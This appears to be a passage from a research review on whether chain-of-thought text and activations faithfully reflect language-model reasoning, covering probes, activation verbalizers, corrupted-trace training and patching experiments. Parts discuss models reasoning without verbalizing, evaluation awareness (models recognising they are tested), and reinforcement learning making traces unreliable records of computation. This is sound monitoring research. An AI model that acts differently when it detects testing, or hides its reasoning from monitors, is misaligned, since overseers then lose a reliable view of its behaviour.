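With difficulty in the baseline, the increase fell by about two-thirds and its interval included zero. Part of the fall may come from a change in method. Kirin originally compressed the 24,576 activation values together with the handful of baseline features, which left the baseline features with almost no weight, but compressed only the activations for the last row. The result also depended slightly on how the software divided the questions for cross-validation. Over 31 arbitrary divisions, the increase ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

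The probe did beat the baseline when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers.

Using only the wording of the same 48 tokens, a simple word-frequency classifier chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the text, scored 0.719 against the probe's 0.740. On the first set of questions, DeBERTa had also matched the probe across questions, at 0.770 against 0.758, while a fine-tuned Qwen model scored only 0.552 and the word-frequency classifier 0.641. A researcher who had tried only the two weaker text classifiers would have concluded that the activations held information missing from the text.

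The signal seems to reflect how soon the model will commit to an answer. In 78% of 237 pairs from the second set, the wrong answer appeared earlier in the text than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying toward a wrong answer. That would be a fact about its behaviour but not a representation of whether its logic is sound. The same-question test was also inconclusive on school mathematics problems (53%) and on a related model (57%).

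Kirin also tested for causal use by steering the model with directions chosen in seven ways, several of them derived from probes. None consistently changed the model's success rate. These trials were small and used older probes, so they don't show that the model ignores the information, but the study gives no evidence that the model uses it and doesn't claim to.

### Tools that translate activations into words

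Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary English, so they are attractive for monitoring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers are increasingly concerned that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect activations directly.

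*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both models first learn from summaries of the text before the activation. A verbalizer could therefore do well partly by recovering that text and describing it. Researchers call this text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) says that text inversion makes it hard to evaluate a related kind of tool, which answers questions about activations.

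*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) exposed the problem in two earlier tools, Patchscopes and LIT, by comparing them with a text-only baseline. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38% with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, but the same Llama model scored 64% from the text alone. The researchers then taught a verbalizer facts about fictional people that the model under study had never learned. A faithful description of that model's activations would have contained none of these facts, yet the tools gave the "correct" answers in 12% to 50% of cases, drawing on the verbalizer's own knowledge.

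Natural language autoencoders have done better on some of these tests. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify attributes such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the essay. Qwen3-8B had no training on the task, though, and DeBERTa's results in Kirin's study show how much fine-tuning the reader can change the results.

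*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stronger test, which gave the same text to three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbalizer produced a different answer for each version. Text inversion can't explain this, because only the weights differed.

The wording of a question to such a tool also needs a control. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested three wordings on the same activations, in cases where the tool should have been able to name the model's answer. The tool succeeded in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The paper concludes that a negative result means little unless the same wording has succeeded in a case with a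 known answer. The 11 successes also need caution, since guessing between "walk" and "drive" would succeed in about 8 of 16 cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used interventions to study evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. They steered the model toward or against awareness and edited prompts to make them more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that both interventions moved the tool's measure in the expected direction. Editing a prompt also changes its words, so a tool that only recovered the text could respond to the edits. Steering is better evidence that the tool reads the activations, because it changes them without changing the prompt.

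## How much of the benefit comes from the form of the text?

Researchers can test the template account without looking inside a model by altering the chain-of-thought text and measuring how much of the gain in accuracy remains. They can change the wording and layout, reorder the steps, or introduce false statements into them. They can make these changes in the worked examples of a prompt, in the traces a model trains on, or in the trace it reads just before answering. The effects differ so much that "form matters more than content" is true of only some of these experiments.

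### Worked examples and filler

Soon after chain-of-thought prompting was introduced, researchers began to suspect that most of its benefit comes from the form of the text. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review the early studies in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh proposed in 2022 that models imitate the answer templates in their prompts, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that models still succeeded when the worked examples contained invalid steps. *Parrot Mind* (2023) developed a similar idea into a theory that a model learns a fixed template for each kind of task, which leaves it much less to learn about the content.

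The success of prompts with invalid worked examples is weak evidence that models don't use the content of their own steps. A worked example is about a different question, so the model doesn't need its results. The example may only prompt the model to write out steps, which it can then work out correctly from the new question.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues fit this reading. They gave models with 2 to 70 billion parameters four worked examples per prompt and checked which keywords in the output also appeared in the examples or the question. Words for sequence and action, such as "before" and "add", matched the examples more often, while numbers in arithmetic problems matched the question more often. The models seem to have taken the structure of their solutions from the examples and the quantities from the problem.

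Yang and colleagues also counted how often the output followed a set pattern of starting quantities, an operation, a derived quantity and a closing statement, as in "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5." They varied the prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by using worked examples from other datasets. The correlation between the count and accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the model. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from a coherent structure rather than from correct individual steps. But they didn't vary correctness separately, and an output that follows the pattern contains a calculated result, so the count measures some content as well as form.

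Reasoning models can also copy too much from an example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case where the example and the new question both used the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums near 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The model carried this over to a question about divisibility by 22 and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both sum to 18. The paper attributes the error to the shared wording. The copied conclusion is still correct if the number uses each digit once, because the digits sum to 36, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, and the only possible pair is 18 and 18.

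Replacing the reasoning text with filler tokens, such as dots, removes its content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studied these tokens, and *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the works showing that models do better if they write extra tokens first. A gain from using dots would support neither the template account nor the store account, since dots have no argumentative style and hold no results. It would show only that the model used the extra positions for parallel computation.

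### Damaged training traces

Training on faulty examples can harm a model's reasoning more than putting them in a prompt, because the model has thousands of examples to learn the fault from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 mathematics traces with correct answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged the traces in various ways and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on each version. For one version, they instead used a similar number of traces with wrong answers. The average in the table covers four mathematics benchmarks, including the 2024 AIME competition.

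| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Undamaged | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

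AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the difference between 40% and 30% is three questions. The small differences in the average are also unreliable. For example, removing a fifth of the keywords led to a lower score (62.3%) than removing all of them. The difference between removing keywords and shuffling steps is larger and appears on all four benchmarks.

The keywords were discourse markers and stock phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify". Removing them took away much of the style of a reasoning trace but left the calculations in order, and most of the gain remained. Putting the steps in random order eliminated the whole gain, even though the shuffled traces kept every sentence, including the keywords.

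The models trained on shuffled traces still learned the style. On AIME they wrote an average of 210 keywords per response, compared with 143 for the model trained on undamaged traces, and their responses were 38% longer. More than 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. This is clear evidence that a model can reproduce a surface template and that the template alone did not improve its answers.

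Li and colleagues summarise their results as "structure, not content", but they use "structure" to mean the logical order of the steps rather than their layout. For example, a correction follows the mistake it corrects, and "Case 2" follows "Case 1". That order depends on what the steps state, so the shuffling result favours accounts in which later text uses earlier results, such as the text-as-store account, over one in which the model only needs to sound like a careful reasoner.

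The deletion result is harder to interpret because a model trained only on final solutions also wrote much shorter responses, about 620 tokens on AIME instead of 13,088. Replacing steps with steps from other problems avoids part of this difficulty. The resulting model wrote about 5,300 tokens on AIME and still did worse than the original.

### Wrong answers and wrong digits

Two other papers found that traces with wrong answers can be good training material. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified the structural and lexical patterns of successful traces and built a synthetic dataset that imitates them. Models trained on it performed about as well as models trained on real reasoning traces. Training on the synthetic traces improved performance even when the researchers altered them to lead to a wrong answer. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning, which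 a smaller model learns from a stronger one's traces, relies significantly on surface patterns. *Shape of Thought* reports that training on a stronger model's traces can beat training on human-annotated solutions, even when every trace ends in a wrong answer.

These results show that a trace can be useful without a correct ending. They don't show that it would still be useful if all its steps were false, because a long solution may go wrong at one point and be sound everywhere else, and a student model could learn from the sound steps.

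Style could also matter for a reason unrelated to templates. *Shape of Thought* suggests that traces from other models help partly because they are closer to what the student would write anyway, which makes them easier to learn from. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found something similar for small models on mathematics problems, where a stronger model's polished answers scored higher on quality but could be worse training data than the small model's own answers. If this explanation is right, a familiar style helps by making the logic easier to learn.

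Randomising digits is a more severe test, since it produces statements like "1 + 1 = 3". Li and colleagues' model lost only 4.3 points on average when trained on examples with 70% of the digits randomised. Because the randomised digits were in the training data, this result doesn't show that the model ignores the digits it writes when it solves a problem.

Suppose the researchers replace 70% of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9. A tenth of the replacements happen to be right, so the correct digit appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. A model trained to predict the next token would still learn to rank the correct digit first, as long as it could work out that digit. When the researchers replace every digit, all ten digits are equally likely, and training no longer favours the correct one. This could explain why accuracy barely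 falls at 70% and collapses at 100%. But the collapse doesn't prove that the model uses the digits in its trace, because the replacement may also have covered the final answers, in which case the model was learning to answer at random.

The original model could also do arithmetic before this training. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning on 17,000 undamaged traces raised its accuracy about as much as letting it try each problem between 2 and 16 times and counting the best attempt. So it could already solve many of the problems some of the time. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and fine-tuning it on long traces helped only marginally. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the stronger model how to organise skills it already had. Training on false sums may not have replaced its knowledge of addition, and it may still have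 written and used correct sums at test time.

### Traces from the wrong maze

To avoid the effects of earlier training, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training data gave the log of a standard search algorithm called A\*. The algorithm repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

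f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the log entry "create 1 4 c1 c2" means that the cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and at a distance of 2 from the goal. Since every entry has an exact meaning, a program can check whether a trace is valid.

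In the "swapped" version of the data, each maze came with its correct path but the log of a different maze. The swap kept the format and vocabulary of the logs but destroyed their connection to the problem. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on logs written in ordinary language. The table shows how often each model found a correct path. Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes. The corridor mazes have long passages and few branches, and the caves have open areas and loops.

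| Model | Training traces | Wilson mazes (%) | Corridor mazes (%) | Caves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| New network | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| New network | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The new network gained as much from irrelevant traces as from correct ones. When the researchers trained networks on another type of maze, the swapped version scored 89.1% on that type, against 56.2% for the unswapped one, and a second random initialisation gave a similar result. None of the swapped networks' traces were valid for the maze being solved. This is the best evidence in this literature that a model can benefit from writing text whose apparent meaning is unrelated to its problem.

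It is less clear why the network benefits. The extra positions may have given it room for parallel computation, as filler could. Or the traces may have been useful only as training material, because a network can learn which cells are neighbours and how to calculate distances even from a log of the wrong maze. Training another network to write an equally long row of dots would help to separate these explanations. At this stage, the network is unlikely to be using a private code of the kind Levy and colleagues describe, because the researchers assigned the logs at random, so nothing in the training data linked a log to the path that followed.

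The results were different for the pretrained model, Qwen3-8B. Swapped traces were no better than no traces on four of the five types of maze tested, and much worse on caves. On the corridor mazes, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points and swapped traces did not raise it. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the two sets of results as largely consistent, and point out that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before. That could explain its near-perfect score on Wilson mazes without traces, but not why only correct traces helped on the corridor mazes, where the content of the trace evidently mattered.

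Even the new network may have used the content of its traces when it was reliable. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. As the proportion of swapped traces increased, accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the proportion approached 100%, where it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But if the network never used the content of its traces, mixing in irrelevant ones should have done little harm. The dip makes more sense if the network relied on its traces when they were correct, did worse when they became unreliable, and found another way to solve the mazes when they were always irrelevant.

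The validity of the traces is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Valmeekam and colleagues stress that correct paths sometimes followed invalid traces. For the network trained on correct Wilson traces, this happened for only 2.3% of the correct paths on Wilson mazes, but it was much more common on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. In one such test, accuracy fell to 16.2% on the mazes that needed the longest searches, and barely half of the correct paths followed a valid trace.

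### Familiar steps in new combinations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept the training traces correct and changed the test problems. They trained small transformers to apply two operations, R and S, to strings of letters. R moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N, and S moves the first letter to the end. For "ABCD", R followed by S gives "NOPQ" and then "OPQN", and the model had to write both strings.

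The models were perfect on combinations they had seen in training. On SS, those trained on RR, RS and SR wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct answer in only 0.01% of cases. Starting from "ABCD", such a model would correctly write "BCDA" as the intermediate string. The correct answer is then "CDAB", but R had always followed S in training, so a model that continued the familiar pattern would write "OPQN".

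Models trained only on RS and tested on SR showed the opposite pattern, with answers that were always correct and intermediate strings that never were. The two operations give the same final result in either order, so a model could follow the RS pattern it had learned and still reach the right answer. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the model had followed the instructions.

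This is close to what the constrained imitation account predicts, and further tests support it. The models scored zero on new arrangements of letters from their training data, so they had apparently not learned either operation in a general form. Models trained only on four-letter strings also scored zero on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four. However, the models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when Zhao and colleagues added examples of it amounting to about 0.015% of the data.

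Zhao and colleagues explain these failures with a bound on the expected error on test problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When Δ is large, the bound allows a large error but doesn't require one. It also applies to any learned model, whether or not the model writes a chain of thought. The bound is therefore compatible with the imitation account but can't be used to distinguish that account from the others.

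The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the questions to test how much the models depended on format. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and changes to the letters and the names of the operations reduced it most. But deleting a letter from "ABCD" changes the problem as well as its format, so even a model that did not depend on format would make more errors.

### Fragments of a trace

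None of these training experiments directly tests which parts of a finished trace a model uses. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* comes closer, because it deleted parts of traces just before the model gave its final answer. It used traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had written for MATH-500, which averaged about 3,500 tokens. With the complete traces, the model was right 92.8% of the time. With half the tokens deleted at random and the rest kept in order, it was right 90.6% of the time. Deleting whole steps at random did similarly little harm.

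Random deletion leaves about half of the intermediate results, so this result fits the store account. But the most useful thing in the store may have been the answer itself. If a trace states a one-token answer five times, the probability that at least one copy survives the deletion of half the tokens is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The model could then copy the answer without using any of the steps. It could also redo some of the missing work while writing out its final solution. Removing every statement of the answer and limiting the model to a few more tokens would be a stricter test.

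### Small models and large ones

The clearest evidence for templates comes from small networks with very narrow training. Training a network only on four-letter strings, or only on mazes, does little to make it learn anything more general. Zhao and colleagues tried to address this objection by training models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their letter puzzles. The larger models failed in similar ways, but the puzzles were just as narrow, so these tests varied model size more than the breadth of the task training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question differs from the unknown training data of a commercial model.

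Fine-tuning on another model's traces may also encourage more imitation than reinforcement learning does. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between the length of traces from teacher models trained with reinforcement learning and the time people needed for the same problems. It concludes that the students distilled from these teachers copied the length of the traces without its link to difficulty. However, the model that Li and colleagues trained on undamaged traces wrote about four times as much on AIME as on the easier MATH-500. Still, a result from a distilled student may not apply to its teacher.

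Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning, either. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze networks further, rewarding only correct paths. The network trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6% accuracy on such mazes, and nearly all of its correct paths still followed valid traces. The network trained on the other type of maze improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, making its traces a much less reliable record of the search. Large reasoning models learn from similar rewards, but they write in ordinary language, and no equivalent program can check every step.

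## Are intermediate results stored in the activations?

Altering a trace can show that a model needs part of the text, but not whether the 5 in "B = 5" was in the model's activations before it wrote the digit. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) named two possibilities in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, an earlier version of their study of equation puzzles. In the puzzle "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?", a "think-to-talk" model would have 3, 5 and 6 in its activations by the end of the question and then write an explanation to match. A "talk-to-think" model would work out each value only when it was about to write it.

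### When each value becomes readable

Kudo and colleagues kept every sum in the test puzzles out of the training puzzles, so their probes could not succeed by memorising that 1 + 2 goes with 3. They counted a value as readable from the first token at which a probe on at least one layer passed 90% accuracy. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles with the structure above.

| Value | Best accuracy before the chain (%) | Best accuracy during the chain (%) | Where the value first becomes readable |
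|---|---|---|---|
| C, from 1 + 2 | 50.6 | 100 | "C = 3" |
| B, from 2 + C | 22.6 | 100 | "B = 5" |
| A, from 1 + B | 18.1 | 100 | "A = 6" |

The model could have computed C at the end of the question, but the value became readable only five equations later. In each case the probe's accuracy rose a few tokens before the digit appeared in the text. All nine models tested on a shorter puzzle also showed this talk-to-think pattern. The 18% for A is probably what a probe achieves by always guessing the most common digit, since probes on five of those nine models scored exactly 17.8% for the final answer before the chain.

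The 50.6% for C is harder to explain. C is the only value in the puzzle that doesn't depend on another variable, and probe accuracy for such sums ranged from 29% to 67% across the nine models before the chain. Some models may compute the first step early on some puzzles, or they may leave the two digits in a form that lets a linear probe do part of the addition. In either case, there is little sign that they go on to the second step. Putting the equations in the order they need to be solved hardly helped. On "A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ?", the probes reached 49% for A and 22% for B before the chain.

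Some puzzles contained an equation that the answer did not require, such as "C = 4 + 5" when A depended only on B. The probes' accuracy on this C never exceeded 44%. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids computing values it does not need. But the model also never wrote this value, so we can't tell whether accuracy was low because the value was not needed or because it was not written. A linear probe could also miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form.

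Llama-3.2-3B's mistakes show that a value can form and then disappear. When the model wrote the wrong digit for B, the probes had often decoded the correct digit at an earlier token.

### Patching one puzzle into another

To find out what the final answer depends on, Kudo and colleagues copied activations between puzzles. "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" has the answer 6, and "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4" has the answer 7. They copied the activations over one equation in the first puzzle, from four layers at a time, into a run on the second, where the model had already written its chain up to the last "A =". A patch succeeded if the model then wrote 6 instead of 7. Patches changed the answer only when they were applied to the chain rather than the question, and mostly near the chain's end. Each step of the chain depended mainly on the step before it.

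These patches show which positions the model reads, but they don't separate the effect of the activations from that of the text. The activations at a written 5 include the embedding of the 5, so copying them is close to editing the digit. The result therefore fits the view that the text stores intermediate results at least as well as it fits Wang's H1. Kudo and colleagues call the chain faithful because the final answer depends on it, and they leave open how much the activations during the question affect the chain's content.

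### Numbers without words

If the text is a store, it should still work in another format. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on long multiplication and on a grid problem. In the grid problem, the model must find the largest total on a path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The standard solution fills in a table,

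D(i, j) = max(D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1)) + W(i, j),

where W(i, j) is the number in a cell and D(i, j) is the best total on any path to it. Without a chain, the model began to struggle at three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. With one, it was almost perfect. Chains that contained only numbers and symbols, without words such as "carry", worked as well as full ones or better.

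The researchers then replaced each intermediate number with a single vector that had ten slots per digit. The number 59, for example, had a 1 in slot 9 for the units and a 1 in slot 5 for the tens. The model predicted this vector from its top-layer activation and received it back as its next input. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, although it fell by 9% on 4-by-5 grids, which involve larger numbers. The vectors serve the same purpose as written digits, because the researchers designed the code, trained the model to produce the right number in it, and fed the result into the first layer. The experiment therefore shows that the external store doesn't have to be language, but not that the model can do without one.

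Changing the stored numbers changed the later steps, as it would in a program. To multiply 8493 by 7, the model first computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, and the product is 59451. When the researchers changed the carry from 2 to 4, the next step became 67 and the model wrote 59471.

Such changes succeeded less often on multiplication than on grids, mainly because the model had learned shortcuts. When the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1, it adjusted the next digit but still wrote 7967 as the product, apparently copying the number from the question. So the model can write a value, or hold one in its activations, without using it later.

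Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the model could do between one stored value and the next. They merged neighbouring entries of a 5-by-5 table into a 3-by-3 one, so that the model sometimes had to do three comparisons and additions before storing a result. It still succeeded when the values had one or two digits but almost always failed when they were larger. Linear probes could read each upcoming value only from about layer 20 upwards, which leaves few layers for the next operation unless the model first writes the value down.

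### Moving one state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the view that activations store intermediate results. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and, as in the 25-task study described earlier, copied single activations from a written chain into a run that had to answer directly. Llama was right on 8.7% of questions when it answered directly and 84.6% with a chain. At least one copied activation made the direct run answer correctly on 99.5% of questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen.

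That figure is high largely because there were so many attempts. With a chain of about 170 tokens and patches at every other layer, there are more than 2,700 possible patches per question. Individual patches succeeded much less often, and their success rate depended on the token they came from.

| Source of the patch | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs, such as "eats" | 41.8 | 47.4 |
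| People and things, such as "ducks" | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Equals signs | 17.2 | 20.3 |
| Results, such as the 13 in "16 − 3 = 13" | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Last quarter of the chain | 22.0 | 23.2 |

Patches from calculated results and from late in the chain did worse than patches from verbs and from the beginning, where the model had calculated little or nothing. The opposite should have happened if the activations accumulated progress towards the answer.

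The patches seem to have worked mainly by getting Llama to start writing a new solution. After a patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out complete reasoning, despite the instruction not to, and 51.8% of the time when it wrote only equations. When it gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than without a patch. An activation from the first words of a chain could start a new solution without containing any result, because it comes from a run with an instruction to reason step by step.

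Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. They took successful patches and replaced the activations with random vectors of the same size, and only 20.7% still gave the right answer. So the content of the activation matters, but that content may be a partial result, a tendency to start reasoning, or an idea of how to approach the problem.

A stricter version allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, too few to write out most solutions. Patches from the last quarter of the chain recovered the most questions, but only after a search through at least 50 combinations of position and layer. This is better evidence that some late activations hold the answer or something close to it, and it shows that their location varies from question to question.

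### When the written chain is wrong

The paper's title refers to the 211 questions on which Llama's chain gave a wrong answer. For all but six of them, patching at least one activation from the wrong chain into the direct run led it to the right answer. Successful patches were rarer on these questions, though, with a median of 8% of patches succeeding per question. When one question with a correct chain and one with a wrong chain are picked at random, the question with the correct chain has the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time.

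One of these questions asks how many more hours a plane that travels 1,200 miles in 3 hours needs for another 2,000 miles. In its chain of thought, the model correctly calculated a speed of 400 miles per hour and a time of 5 hours, but then subtracted the first 3 hours and answered 2. After a patch from the word "Rate", the model calculated the speed and time again and answered 5 without subtracting.

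Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the information needed for the solution was present in the activations but did not determine the answer. In this example, the right answer also appeared in the text, one step before the end. Patching also gave the model thousands of new attempts at a question it could nearly solve, and at least one was likely to succeed. Sampling the same number of new chains for each question would show how many of the recoveries depend on anything in the original chain.

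In their follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas used the outcomes of such patches as labels for the probes described earlier. When they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, the mean AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.55 for Llama and from 0.80 to 0.53 for Qwen, so position alone does not explain how well the probes did.

They then tried to replace the chain with one change to the activations. For each question they averaged the activations that recovered the answer (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻), and computed the direction

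d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

Before the model generated any text in the direct run, they rotated its last activation to point along d. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Both models did better than with a written chain of thought (69% and 77%), and they wrote only 19 tokens on average.

The researchers used the correct answer to sort the activations, so these numbers may not show that the answer was already inside the model. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the answer is a single letter or a choice such as yes or no. An average of activations that make a model say "B" may be little more than a direction for saying "B". Two of the study's results support this reading. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task removed the whole gain, as expected if each direction carried its own question's answer. Rotating towards the failed activations left only 9% of Llama's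 answers and 16% of Qwen's correct, which is worse than guessing on questions with so few options. However, responses without a readable answer also counted as wrong, which may account for part of this low accuracy.

This kind of shortcut is harder to use on the arithmetic tasks, and the models still wrote out steps for them. The rotation shortened Llama's reasoning on GSM8K from 179 tokens to 39, but it did not move the calculation out of the text. The researchers also trained a model to predict the right direction from the direct prompt's activations, without a chain or an answer key, but this first attempt produced no improvement.

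### A network that keeps its steps to itself

A clearer case of an unwritten result comes from a model with special training. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined CODI, a method that teaches a model to replace its written chain with a few vectors. The model feeds each vector back into its first layer in place of a word. They used a transformer with three layers and six such latent steps, and gave it sequences of numbers with the rule

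s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the first calculation gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 50. The model never writes this 14 but has to use it in the second calculation, 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which leaves a remainder of 7, the answer.

Liang and Pan looked for this value with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier in the computation. The correct value had an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the six latent steps. To test whether the model used the value, they changed the second input so that the model no longer gave the original answer, then patched in single activations from the original run. A patch at the marker just before the latent steps could restore every answer. Patches at the first and second latent steps restored about 80% and 70%, and patches at later steps restored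 none. When they blocked attention from the answer position to all the latent steps and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

This is an internal state in the full sense. In the late latent steps, however, the value was still readable even where patching it had no effect, so a successful readout doesn't by itself show that the model uses the value.

The model did not extend this method to longer sequences. With three calculations, it formed both intermediate values. With four to 31, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, and varying the number of latent steps from 1 to 20 did not change this. Liang and Pan explain that the model often doesn't need the earlier values. For example, multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, whatever the previous value was. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and so merge some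 values, meaning that different values give the same remainder. On average, fewer than one step follows the last merger, so the model can often find the answer from the last few inputs. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no multiplier merged any values. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

A correct answer after 31 steps therefore doesn't show that a model carried a value through all of them. The network was tiny, and larger ones may carry more, but the same caution applies to any task where early inputs rarely affect the answer.

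### A number that the text does not determine

All the values discussed so far can be worked out from the question, so a model that loses one can compute it again. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asked whether it was a particular number. They asked each model about each of the ten numbers 200 times, in separate conversations. If a model chooses a number before it sees the question and answers truthfully, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1, because exactly one of them matches its choice.

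The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which nearly always said no. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09, but this seems to have been a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 when it chose from three numbers and 0.08 when it chose from twenty.

Huang and colleagues conclude that language models lack a persistent hidden state, but the architecture makes a narrower conclusion more plausible. Identical text produces identical activations, so a model can't have chosen 4 one time and 7 another if the conversation up to the question was the same. At most, it can settle on the same number every time. The GPT-4o version came close to this when the researchers reduced the randomness of its sampling. It said yes to 7 in about 90% of trials and hardly ever to anything except 6 or 7.

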